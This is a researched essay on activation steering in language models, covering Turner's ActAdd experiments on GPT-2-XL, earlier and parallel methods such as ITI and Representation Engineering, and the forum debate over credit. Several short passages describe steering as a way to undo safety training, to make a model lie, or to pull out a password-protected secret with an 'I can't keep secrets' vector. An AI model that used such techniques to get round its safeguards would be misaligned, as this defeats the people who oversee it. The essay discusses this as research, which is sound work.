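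The team then varied the coefficient from −1 to 4 at layers 6 and 16. At layer 6, a larger coefficient made the wedding text easier to predict but quickly made the other text harder to predict. At layer 16, the benefit grew up to a coefficient of about 3 without making the other text harder to predict, and beyond that the model got worse. The effect at layer 16 also levelled off and worked in only one direction, like that of the top-right vector in the maze. Several of the demonstrations used coefficients above 3, so the researchers conceded that some had probably damaged the model's abilities.

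Finally, they compared steering with typing the word " weddings" in front of each sentence. To keep the positions the same, they put a space in front of each sentence in the steered runs. Turner and colleagues give the same four perplexity ratios in their paper:

| Sentences | Steering, layer 16, coefficient 1 | " weddings" typed in front |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About shipping | 0.994 | 1.132 |

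On the wedding sentences, the two methods lowered perplexity by similar amounts, 12.5% and 11%, and without an uncertainty estimate the gap between them means little. The difference is much clearer on the shipping sentences, where typing the word raised perplexity by 13% and steering left it almost unchanged. Steering at layer 16 is therefore not equivalent to inserting the word.

That conclusion may not hold for earlier layers, where steering also made the shipping sentences harder to predict. The comparison is also uneven, because the team picked layer 16 after testing all the layers on these same texts but did not tune the prompt.

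The researchers wrote that no prompt engineer would put a bare "weddings" in front of a text, and that a realistic prompt might be "In the following text, talk about weddings a lot." They said they only wanted to find out whether steering works by inserting a token, and the test is reasonable for that purpose. But elsewhere in the post they summarised the result as showing that steering is "more effective and less disruptive" than the equivalent prompt. Readers could easily mistake this for a claim about prompting in general, but the researchers did not test a realistic prompt.

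### Restaurant reviews

A second perplexity test used sentiment instead of a topic. The team sorted about 10,000 Yelp reviews of one Las Vegas buffet restaurant by star rating into negative (one or two stars), neutral (three) and positive (four or five). It sampled 100 reviews from each group, split them into sentences and added a vector made from the word " worst".

At nearly every layer and coefficient, the vector helped most with the negative reviews, less with the neutral ones and least with the positive ones, as one would expect if it carries negative sentiment. But the effect was small, since the lowest perplexity ratio was about 0.96 even on negative reviews. After layer 4, perplexity fell on all three groups, so the vector made positive reviews more likely too.

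The team took the general fall as evidence that the vector was not damaging the model, but they also described it as more disruptive than the wedding vector because it affected texts it was not aimed at. This may have happened because " worst" suggests a customer review as well as a negative opinion. Every text in the test was a restaurant review, so the results can't separate the two. The labels also add some noise, because each sentence received the rating of its whole review, and a negative review may contain a neutral sentence about parking.

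### How far the measurements go

The perplexity tests show that a steering vector can make text on its topic easier to predict while leaving some other text nearly unaffected. The tests improve on reading selected samples, but they cover a narrow range of text. The wedding and shipping sentences came from two essays by GPT-4, the unrelated texts totaled dozens of sentences, and all the reviews were of one restaurant. The August paper used a much larger collection of web documents. The team also wrote that blinded human ratings and ChatGPT ratings agreed with its results, but it didn't publish those ratings in the post. All the published results come from GPT-2-XL, although team members and a colleague had also run experiments on two larger models.

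A ratio close to 1 on unrelated text is also weaker evidence than it looks, because perplexity on existing text is good at detecting broad damage but can miss a small chance of going off topic at every step. In a comment on *ActAdd*, the forum announcement of the August paper, a reader suggested that wedding words might still become proportionally more likely in unrelated text, just not by enough to show in the average. Suppose the probability of " wedding" at some point in a shipping report rises fifty-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.005. The other tokens then lose about 0.5% of their total probability, and if all of them lose the same share, perplexity rises by only about 0.5%. But a model that writes hundreds of tokens at these probabilities would be quite likely to mention a wedding, and might then stay on the subject.

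### Hopes for alignment

The team hoped that similar vectors might one day change what a model is trying to do. They imagined that developers could adjust a model by adding a "be nice" vector with a coefficient of 3. They also imagined that the technique might allow only "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications", and said they were highly uncertain how promising it was.

In making the hopeful case for steering, Turner argued that training a model to produce nice-sounding answers might only teach it to memorise them. If shard theory is right that the situation determines which of a network's goals are active, the activations should contain information about the active goal, and steering could act on it. This is speculation for GPT-2-XL, because the experiments measured which words the model produced or predicted, not its goals. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that the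 model was not capable enough for them to demonstrate any effect on reasoning tasks.

Turner listed three conditions that he thought would be sufficient for a helpfulness vector to work well:

1. Training has already given the network some machinery for being helpful.
2. Some direction in activation space engages that machinery more strongly without interfering much with the network's other abilities.
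3. Some pair of inputs produces activations that differ mainly along that direction.

Because of the first condition, he did not expect steering to replace training from human feedback, even if everything else went well. He considered the second condition probable if shard theory is right, and the third probable given the second. The big problem, he wrote, was knowing which pair of inputs to use. The failed French vector illustrates this, since its pair looked suitable to the researchers but did not isolate the property they wanted.

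The method could also make models worse. Turner and colleagues cite their own anger and conspiracy-theory vectors as examples of possible misuse. They add that if safety training makes bad behaviour unlikely but doesn't remove it from the model, steering may be able to bring it back.

Turner described one experiment, which he credited to Tristan Hume, that would test more than style. Researchers would tell a capable model to keep a secret unless the user gives a password, and check that it refuses without one. They would then look for an "I can't keep secrets" vector that makes the model reveal the secret in many situations. Turner gave a 65% probability that a competent team could do this within eight months.

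## What had academic researchers already done, and what did they publish at the same time?

In their May 2023 post, Turner's team credited earlier researchers with being the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations. The team claimed only to be the first to do it without "machine optimization", meaning a training procedure that searches for the vector. Whether they were right depends on how the earlier researchers obtained their vectors. Within five months of the post, two academic groups published closely related methods, and both tested them on a standard benchmark.

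### Arithmetic on words and faces

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues trained word2vec, a small network that gives every word a vector. They found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The vectors are stored in a fixed lookup table, so this arithmetic reveals a regularity in the table but doesn't change what a network does while it runs.

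Work on image generators is a closer precedent. These networks turn a latent vector, a list of numbers describing a picture, into the picture. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, used a "smile vector" to make generated faces smile, and credited Larsen and colleagues with earlier arithmetic of this kind. *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018) describes how to compute such a vector by averaging the latent vectors of 1,000 smiling faces and subtracting the average for 1,000 faces without a smile.

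White also found that his smile vector made faces less masculine, because the women in his photo collection smiled more often than the men. He had to balance the groups before averaging. A contrast pair of single prompts can also differ in unintended ways, and there is no averaging to reduce the effect of those differences.

### Vectors that reproduce a sentence

A year before the GPT-2-XL post, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, added vectors to the activations of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. They wanted to know whether some vector could make the unmodified model write any sentence they chose. For a target sentence $x$ of $T$ tokens, they looked for

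$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

where $z$ is the added vector. They started from random numbers, measured how probable the model found the sentence with $z$ in place, and adjusted $z$ by gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights. Here the weights stayed frozen. Afterwards, they gave the model only a start marker and the finished vector, and let it pick the most likely token at each step.

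The researchers scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share and reaches 100 for identical texts. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 scored 100 when added at every position and over 99 when added only at the first. Vectors added to the token embeddings scored 34, and those added just before the output scored 7. Turner's team later also found that middle layers worked best.

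The vector is large enough to store the sentence, which makes near-perfect recovery less surprising. The researchers estimate that the vector takes up 1,536 bytes, while a 128-word sentence typed out as text takes up about 896. They therefore repeated the test with shuffled sentences and random tokens. Recovery was worse for the shuffled sentences and worst for the random tokens, which suggests that the vectors rely partly on what the model has learned about English.

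The sentiment experiment comes closest to later steering methods. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, found a vector for each, and averaged the two groups. To change the sentiment of a new sentence, they found its vector $z$ and computed

$$\hat z_{\text{target}} = z + \lambda\,(\bar z_{\text{target}} - \bar z_{\text{source}})$$

With $\lambda = 1.5$, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Steering from positive to negative worked less well. At the same strength, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste, and it became "the taste is unpleasant." only at $\lambda = 2$.

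A separate classifier checked whether the sentiment had flipped, and BLEU measured how much of the original wording survived. The method scored about as well as several networks that other researchers had designed for such tasks, but techniques borrowed from machine translation scored much better. The arithmetic needs labels to sort the sentences into positive and negative, although Subramani and colleagues call it "fully unsupervised". Ten sentences per group were enough for competitive results.

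This method applies the smile-vector technique to a language model by subtracting one group's average vector from another's. However, it uses gradient descent to find each vector in those averages, with a separate run for every new sentence. It also rewrites an existing sentence, while ActAdd changes how a model continues a prompt.

### Editing what a model attributes to a person

In April 2023, a month before the GPT-2-XL post, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced a method called REMEDI. It changes what a model writes about one person or thing, by replacing the activation at a single token and a single layer:

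$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{entity}}$ is the activation at a name such as "John", and $h_{\text{attr}}$ is the model's average activation over a description such as "plays the oboe". Training finds the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ by rewarding edits that make a suitable continuation more likely, such as "the concert hall" after "John went to work at", and penalising edits that change the model's predictions between the name and the continuation. When the model already associates something else with the name, a third term in the training objective makes the old association less likely.

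Hernandez and colleagues tested REMEDI on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave the model one sentence from a person's biography and checked whether it ranked the right occupation first among 28. They trained REMEDI on 5,000 examples and tested it on 5,000 others.

| How the model receives the biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% |
| In the prompt | 55% |
| As a REMEDI edit | 66% |
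| Both | 71% |

The edit alone therefore worked better than the text alone, with almost no loss of fluency. But the edit was trained on this task, while nobody had tuned the prompt. In another test, a prompt placed Leonhard Euler in the field of opera, but GPT-J still described him as a mathematician. When the same information was added as an edit, GPT-J described him as a composer.

In the June 2024 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues list REMEDI under "per-query gradient-based search". That label fits Subramani's vectors, but REMEDI learns $W$ and $b$ once and then handles new people and occupations without further training. REMEDI still needs optimisation and thousands of examples before the first edit.

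### Adding and subtracting weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, had applied similar arithmetic to a model's weights. Their task vector, as *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) defines it, is the element-wise difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the original:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$$

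Adding several task vectors to the original model should produce one model that can do all the tasks, and subtracting one should remove an ability. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) uses the usual tests. It tests addition by measuring average accuracy over all the tasks, and subtraction by finding the lowest accuracy on the unwanted task that still preserves at least 95% of the performance on a control task. The 95% requirement is a direct check for off-target effects.

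Turner's team described task arithmetic as a "dual" version of their method, and forum readers argued about how the team had cited it. Both methods subtract one set of values from another (weights in task arithmetic, activations in Turner's method) and use a coefficient to set the strength, but task arithmetic requires fine-tuning the model first.

### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) presented a method, ITI, intended to make language models repeat fewer falsehoods. The paper appeared in June 2023, and NeurIPS accepted it later that year. Earlier research had suggested that a model's activations can carry information about whether a statement is true even when the model writes something false. ITI tries to make the output reflect that information.

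The researchers used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It supplies several true and false answers to each question, which gave them 5,918 labelled pairs of question and answer. With LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on each question followed by one answer, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. The model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head outputs 128 numbers.
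2. For each head they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. Many probes did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The best, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% on answers it had not seen in training.
3. They ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy and kept the top $K$.
4. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average output for false answers from the average for true ones. This gives the direction $\theta$, which they call the mass mean shift. They also measured $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction.
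5. While the model wrote an answer, they shifted each selected head's output by $\alpha\sigma\theta$ at every new token.

In the researchers' notation, the attention part of layer $l$ then computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\Big(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\Big)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream. The matrix $P$ converts it into the smaller space of head $h$, Att brings in information from other positions, and $Q$ converts the result back. For heads outside the top $K$, $\theta$ is zero. Li and colleagues also released a LLaMA-2 model with the shift stored as a bias.

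The formula doesn't specify $K$ or $\alpha$, so the researchers tried a range of values and chose 48 heads and a strength of 15. This strength shifts each selected head's output fifteen standard deviations along its direction, far beyond its usual range.

#### Results on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues let each method learn from 5% of the questions. Few-shot prompting puts questions with good answers before the new question, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model's weights on such answers. Two language models, trained as judges by other researchers, rated each answer as true or false and as informative or not. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that always replies "I have no comment" scores poorly.

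| LLaMA-7B with | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

ITI clearly improved the written answers and beat fine-tuning on the main score, but few-shot prompting did better than ITI. Combining the two added another two points. ITI made almost no difference on the multiple-choice version, which tests whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

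The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that researchers had trained to follow instructions. A separate test used half the questions to find the directions and the other half to evaluate them, then swapped the halves. In this test, Alpaca's main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract calls this score truthfulness, but the share of true answers is a different measure, which rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. For Vicuna, another version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the main score rose from 51.5% to 74.0% and the share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6%.

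Vicuna's two scores show the trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. Their ratio implies that about 93% of its answers were informative before the intervention and about 84% afterwards. As the researchers increased $\alpha$ on LLaMA-7B, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, and the main score first rose and then fell. The researchers recommend that users choose $\alpha$ by trial and error, according to how much a false answer would harm them.

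The intervention also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. On LLaMA-7B, cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which means perplexity rose by about 38%. On Vicuna, perplexity roughly doubled. Li and colleagues consider this effect relatively small, but it is much larger than the wedding vector's effect on unrelated sentences, though ITI also intervenes far more often.

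#### Does the direction matter?

The researchers tested whether any disturbance of the selected heads would produce the same gain by comparing several directions, each at the best strength they could find. Without intervention, the main score was 30.5%. A random direction raised it to 31.2%, the direction from the probe's weights to 34.8%, and the mass mean shift to 42.3%. The random direction disturbed the model's predictions much less than the mean shift did, but a larger random shift presumably would not have scored better, because the search covered different strengths. This control is stronger than the forum team's because it uses a benchmark score rather than a reading of sample texts.

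Choosing heads helped too. When the researchers intervened on all of them, the main score was only 35.4%.

They then tried the same directions and settings on three other sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions from Google users, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. For the first two sets, GPT-4 had written one plausible false answer per question. These modest gains show that ITI did not merely fit the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but the tests didn't measure whether written answers also became more truthful outside that benchmark.

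### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues combined steering with the related task of reading a concept from a model's activations. To read a concept, they run the model on inputs that vary in that concept, such as statements it must complete honestly or dishonestly, and record the activations, usually at the last token. They then subtract the activations in pairs and apply principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. They call this direction the reading vector and can usually find it with 5 to 128 inputs.

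The dot product of the reading vector with a new activation gives a score for the concept. Using the honesty score, the researchers could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest in new examples. On TruthfulQA, they used a truthfulness vector to choose among the answers to each question. With the largest LLaMA-2 chat model, this gave 66% to 70% accuracy, depending on the inputs used to produce the vector, compared with 30% when they chose the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. The procedure finds the direction without labels, but it needs a few labelled examples to determine the vector's sign and which layer to use.

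Zou and colleagues also added the reading vector to the model's activations. In their examples, this made a model tell the truth despite a prompt to lie, and subtracting the vector made an honest model say the world's highest mountain was in the United States. By contrast, neither of the maze vectors had worked both when added and when subtracted.

"Representation Engineering" also tested two alternatives to the fixed reading vector. The first, a contrast vector, is computed separately for each input. The researchers run the user's question once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, subtract the activations, and add the result to the ordinary run. The second, LoRRA, fine-tunes small additional matrices until the model's activations shift in much the same way without an added vector. For comparison, the researchers included a variant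 of ActAdd that uses only the last token of the two instructions, which they found worked better than the original.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| ActAdd variant | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The paper's headline gain of 18 points came from the contrast vector on the 13B model, a method that takes more than three times the usual computation. The fixed vectors, which are closest to ActAdd and ITI, gained between 3 and 7 points. So the table is stronger evidence for intervening on activations in general than for adding one vector to every input.

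Zou and colleagues also compared ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression, which is trained to separate better situations from worse ones, classified them most accurately, but adding its direction barely changed the model's output. A difference of averages did well on both tests. Li and colleagues had similarly found that their probe's direction steered less well than the mass mean shift. A direction that detects a property well may therefore be a poor choice for steering.

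They also used LoRRA to discourage immoral choices in text-based games. It lowered the smaller model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 with almost no loss of game reward. LoRRA fine-tunes the model, so this result is not evidence about adding vectors.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Where the vector comes from | Where it goes | Data needed | Main evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence vectors (May 2022) | Gradient descent for each sentence | A middle layer, at the first or every position | The sentence, plus 10 to 100 labelled examples per class for sentiment | Sentence recovery, Yelp sentiment transfer |
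| Task arithmetic (December 2022) | Weights after fine-tuning minus weights before | The model's weights | A training set for each task | Accuracy on target and control tasks |
| REMEDI (April 2023) | A learned map applied to a description | One token at one layer | About 5,000 examples | Accuracy on occupations, fluency |
| ActAdd (May 2023) | Difference between two prompts | The residual stream before one layer, usually at the front | Two prompts | Selected samples, perplexity on small sets of text |
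| ITI (June 2023) | Average for true answers minus average for false ones | Selected attention heads, at every new token | 40 to a few hundred labelled examples | TruthfulQA and three other question sets |
| Reading vector (October 2023) | Main direction among many differences | Chosen layers | 5 to 128 inputs | TruthfulQA and many smaller tests |
| Contrast vector (October 2023) | Difference between two instructed runs of the same input | Chosen layers | Two instructions | TruthfulQA |

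ActAdd needed the least data, and in May 2023 it also had the weakest evaluation.

### Was the forum team first without optimisation?

The claim can apply only to language models, because White and others had already subtracted averages in image generators. "Optimization" must also mean gradient descent or something like it, since the forum team did search for good prompts, layers and coefficients.

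With those limits, the claim is consistent with the work from 2022 and early 2023. Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent for every sentence, and Hernandez and colleagues used it to train their map. Turner and colleagues name both as pioneers of activation engineering. They also mention the Plug and Play Language Model of 2019, which changed activations during generation but used a classifier and gradients to find each change.

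The closest challenge to the forum team's priority comes from Merullo and colleagues (2023), whose work the forum post lists as parallel. They found that when a model turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", one of its feed-forward layers adds a particular vector, and that adding the same vector in an unrelated context turns "China" into "Beijing". Like the forum team, they obtained the vector without gradient descent. The forum team can therefore claim little or no lead in simply reusing a recorded activation. It has a better claim to being first to steer tone and topic with a vector from two prompts that anyone can write. Later researchers give the team roughly this credit. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), for example, begins its history of the technique with the team's use of "opposing prompts".

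ITI appeared a few weeks after the post, so it does not affect the claim. Its best direction is also a simple difference of averages, although it uses trained probes to choose the attention heads.

### Who knew of whom?

The forum team knew the earlier work by the time they published. In an appendix to their post, they discuss Subramani's vectors as the most closely related research and also cover REMEDI, task arithmetic, word2vec and the smile vector. The appendix does not show whether they had read these papers before running their experiments.

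ITI's independence is harder to establish. Turner and colleagues write that Li's group developed it "independently", which is some evidence because Turner's group had an interest in claiming influence. The dates also make independence plausible, since Li and colleagues tested three models against several baselines and would have had only weeks to do so if they had started after reading the post. Four of the five researchers had also worked on an earlier paper in which they edited the activations of a network that plays the board game Othello to change its moves, so they could have reached the idea from their own work.

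Still, the two groups had some connections. Both thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two well-known interpretability researchers, for comments or discussions, and Li and colleagues cite other work from the Alignment Forum. The June 2024 revision of their paper also cites the GPT-2-XL post as an example of style transfer with steering vectors. They therefore knew of the post by then, but may not have known of it when they designed ITI. The evidence favours concurrent work but doesn't rule out some influence.

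*Representation Engineering* is a successor, published five months after the GPT-2-XL post and two months after the ActAdd preprint. In their March 2025 revision, Zou and colleagues describe ActAdd as the culmination of "a series of blog posts", cite ITI, and present their own methods as improvements on this line of work.

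## How did forum readers review the work?

The comment thread under the GPT-2-XL post was its first public review. Readers commented under usernames, the team could reply and edit the post, and nobody had to decide whether to accept the work. Some comments were ordinary praise. Readers also ran their own experiments, and there was a long argument about whether academics had already had the same idea.

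### Praise, with conditions

Thomas Kwa called the post "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen" and said it lowered his estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by around 1%. When another reader asked what he ranked below it, Kwa answered that training a model from human feedback steers a black box, while this method gave researchers some control over the model's internals and a list of concrete questions to work on. He also thought it had an advantage over research that traces a network's inner mechanisms, because he considered that research slow.

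Kwa did not expect anyone to make a dangerously capable system safe by adding a "be nice" vector, and he thought it unclear whether the method would work in the situations where alignment researchers would need it. He also objected to the team's earlier name, "algebraic value editing", because nobody knows what a model's values are, let alone how to edit them. Turner replied that he had dropped the name for that reason. On 25 May, Kwa added that he now found training from human feedback more impressive for what it gets systems to do, though he still thought activation editing had opened up more promising directions.

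Kwa had some connection to the work, since the post thanks 19 people by name for feedback and thoughts, including Kwa and Oliver Habryka, the moderator who later defended its literature review. A LessWrong moderator also "curated" the post, which means selecting it to be featured on the site, but expressed a lot of uncertainty about how useful the method would be.

### A French vector from half-translated sentences

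The team had spent about an hour failing to make GPT-2-XL speak French. One reader proposed contrasting a speaker from Quebec who slips into French mid-sentence with an American who speaks only English. Another reader then built a vector from text that changes language partway through:

1. They took three random sentences from Wikipedia and translated each into French.
2. They marked the boundaries between matching phrases in the two versions.
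3. For each boundary, they wrote a sentence that began in English and switched to French at that point.
4. They added the activations for every mixed sentence and subtracted those for the English original.

With this vector, the smallest GPT-2 switched from English to something that looked like French but made no sense. When the reader gave the unsteered model a French prompt, its output was no better and drifted into Spanish. The vector therefore worked about as well as the model's limited French allowed.

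Turner tried the same vectors on GPT-2-XL. Adding them before layer 6 ruined the text, adding them before layer 16 made the model mention French and use it a little, and adding them before layer 20 made it switch to French fairly quickly. But the reader's code added 56 vectors at once, each with a coefficient of 1. Turner found that a coefficient of 0.8 still worked but 0.5 did not. He estimated that at this strength over 90% of the content at the altered positions came from the added vectors, which made him more sceptical of the method. He concluded that nobody had yet shown a model switching fluently to French and continuing to make sense. The reader then set up GPT-J, which can write in French, for further tests.

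### Does "Love" need "Hate"?

The team had written that adding "Love" minus "Hate" works better than adding "Love" alone. A reader doubted this and rated texts without knowing which vector had produced them. "Love" alone gave the more loving text 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" 12 times, with several ties. Each gave the more coherent text 13 times.

If the two vectors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time, so the test found no sign that the subtraction helps. The test had only one rater and was too small to rule out a moderate advantage. Turner replied that pairing had worked better early in the project, probably with other prompts, but that he had no experiment to cite. The reader also suggested that the software the team used might explain the result, but withdrew this after Turner pointed out that the software doesn't change the model's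 computations.

The post gives an example in which "Love" alone, with a coefficient of 10, failed to make the text loving. This is compatible with the blind test because the reader used a coefficient of 5 and judged many texts. It is unclear from the two results how much the contrast pair contributes in this case.

### Why very large coefficients can be harmless

Another comment explained why the anger vector still gave readable text with a coefficient of 2,000. Its writer was probably a member of the team, having considered saving the explanation for a follow-up post. The cause is GPT-2's rescaling of the residual stream, a step called layer normalisation (LN). If $v$ is the steering vector, $r$ is everything else at that position and $c$ is the coefficient, then for large $c$

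$$\mathrm{LN}(c\,v + r) \approx \mathrm{LN}(v)$$

Attention uses only the normalised values, so the enormous numbers never reach other positions. The commenter checked this with the tuned lens, a tool that estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. At the altered positions, the prediction was already settled at layer 20, where the vector was added. Turner also concluded that the text can stay readable as long as later positions don't need the information the vector has overwritten.

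One reader guessed that the wedding vector broke the text at a coefficient of only 100 because of the two sentences used to make it. Someone who says "I do not talk about weddings constantly" sounds like a person who talks about them a great deal, so the two sentences may be close in meaning and the difference between them may be unnatural. Nobody in the thread tested this guess.

### Other checks and suggestions

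A reader who works on high-dimensional geometry pointed out that half of the wedding vector stays fairly close in direction to the whole. The reader calculated the angle between them in their head as 60 degrees and allowed a 20% chance of a numerical error. The correct figure is typically 45 degrees, which makes the argument slightly stronger.

One reader tried the method on LLaMA-7B, where the love vector worked but the vector meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome did not. Another reader added a version of the method to a tool for studying agents in simple grid worlds and measured how each component's contribution to a decision changed as the coefficient went from −10 to 10.

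One reader was surprised that the method worked at all when the words in the two prompts didn't line up. This reader suggested averaging the activation differences across many pairs of prompts and adding the average at every position of the new text. The team had acknowledged in a footnote that it hadn't tried averaging. Contrastive activation addition, which appeared that December, is based on averaging.

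### What the prediction markets could settle

Before the results came out, Martin Randall set up markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, on whether the technique would work. The team resolved them in an appendix to its post. Turner had said in March that the team would go by "qualitative judgment", so the outcomes mainly reflect the team's own view of its samples. The markets were more useful as a record of what people expected. One reader liked the idea of finding out in advance whether a result is "obvious", since it is easy to claim afterwards that everyone knew.

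A prediction market about larger models was still open after the post appeared, and a reader put another 1,000 units of play money into it. The team reported in a reply that steering worked about as well on Vicuna-13B as on GPT-2-XL, or slightly better, but that GPT-J was harder to steer for an unknown reason.

After the French experiment, one reader overstated the French vector's success by counting three of four challenges as met, with only a truth-telling vector still to find.

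### The dispute over related work

The commenter Dan H asked for a more thorough related-work section and said that empirical papers usually discuss ten or more earlier works there. He looked for a mention of task arithmetic, the method that adds and subtracts differences between weights, and after many minutes found one sentence about it in a footnote.

Habryka counted about ten works in the section and thought that was plenty. Another reader realized that a formatting break had made the literature review look finished after its first few paragraphs. Dan H accepted this but kept his main objection. The works after the break were much older, and the recent paper he considered closest was still mentioned only in a footnote. He worried that forum readers who had never seen this kind of arithmetic would think the post was more original than it was. He also asked what Kwa's praise implied about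 the forum's ability to notice progress made elsewhere if academics with no special concern about AI catastrophe had published a similar idea in December.

A reader answered that task arithmetic needs many training steps on a lot of data, while a steering vector needs only forward passes on a tiny amount of text. The reader added that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October 2022, so the academics were not clearly first either. Dan H replied that the usual convention dates an idea by its first full paper on arXiv. He also asked whether steering vectors performed worse than task arithmetic, and said any conference would require that comparison.

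Habryka objected that Dan H's own papers described related work just as briefly. Dan H answered that he and his co-authors had devoted about half of one of those papers to comparing their method with the two most similar methods. He admitted that he had written his first comment quickly and that it would have been better to name the comparison he wanted.

A second researcher then sided with Dan H. This researcher had assumed the post was basically the same as the task arithmetic paper, and said a paragraph the team had since added didn't help. The researcher wrote that readers should be "pretty worried" about LessWrong's collective judgement, because only one person had raised the point and a moderator had nitpicked him for it. The researcher added that others with the expertise to raise it had given up on commenting.

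Turner replied that the two methods were very different, since his team changed activations and left the weights alone. He added that the literature review cited 14 papers and that he had written it with the second researcher's criticism of LessWrong posts in mind. He did not think Habryka had been nitpicking, because Dan H had misread the post. Elsewhere in the thread, Turner was less confident about which method mattered more, writing that task vectors would probably be more important for alignment if steering turned out to change only style.

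#### How different are the methods?

In a longer reply, the second researcher called the post much more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong and thought Dan H had focused too much on one paper. The broader complaint was that the post adapted well-explored ideas from image models and other language-model research but presented them as a new way of interacting with language models. On this view, it makes little difference whether researchers change weights or activations, or whether they find a direction by training or averaging, because averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent".

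For a simple classifier, this last claim is exactly right. Suppose researchers train weights $w$ to separate two equally large groups of activations by minimising the average of $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot h})$, where $y$ is $+1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other. Starting from $w=0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{4}\,\big(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-\big)$$

which is the difference of the averages, up to a constant. With one prompt in each group, it is the ActAdd vector.

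But a method that stops after one step can behave differently from one that continues. In the ITI experiments published that June, the difference of averages steered LLaMA-7B better than the direction from a fully trained probe. The researcher showed that the methods are closely related, but determining which works better requires an experiment.

Dan H's opponents agreed that a direct comparison with task arithmetic was worth making. The reader who had defended the method as efficient called such a comparison, for example on reducing toxic text, "a very sensible experiment for a peer reviewer to ask for". Nobody in the thread ran the experiment. Turner and colleagues later made toxicity reduction one of their paper's main tests and claimed state-of-the-art results on it.

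### What the criticism changed

The team removed the misleading break, moved related work from the footnotes into one appendix with subheadings, and added the paragraph on task arithmetic. It later softened that paragraph to say that steering "may have" advantages over fine-tuning, where it had said "has". Turner had offered the second researcher a clearer version, which explained that steering changes the forward pass and not the weights, but the post still has the shorter one. The post's conclusion still calls activation additions "a brand new way to interact with language models", although the researcher had objected to almost the same words. In the paper, by contrast, Turner and colleagues list as one of their contributions that they "unify past literature on related topics".

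A LessWrong moderator suggested that posting there is more like submitting to a journal than publishing in one, so a comment about a missing comparison is part of the process. The analogy fits the corrections to the literature review better than it fits the missing comparison, because a journal editor can withhold publication until the researchers run the experiment, whereas this post was already public and featured on the site.

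### Turner's complaint about citations

In 2024, Turner made the opposite complaint about credit. In the comment recalling his early prediction about language models, he wrote that the maze paper and the GPT-2 work were "under-cited/-credited" in the growing field of activation engineering, and he supplied ready-made references for both.

A citation count would be a poor test of this. Citations of the GPT-2 work are split between a forum post and a preprint, each with its own suggested reference, and a total wouldn't show how many papers should have cited the work but did not. Later academic papers on steering, including *Representation Engineering* and the 2024 revision of the ITI paper, cite the GPT-2 work, which counts against any claim that academics ignored it. These citations don't help in judging the complaint about the maze paper, whose subject is further from what most steering researchers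 study.

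## What changed when the forum post became a paper?

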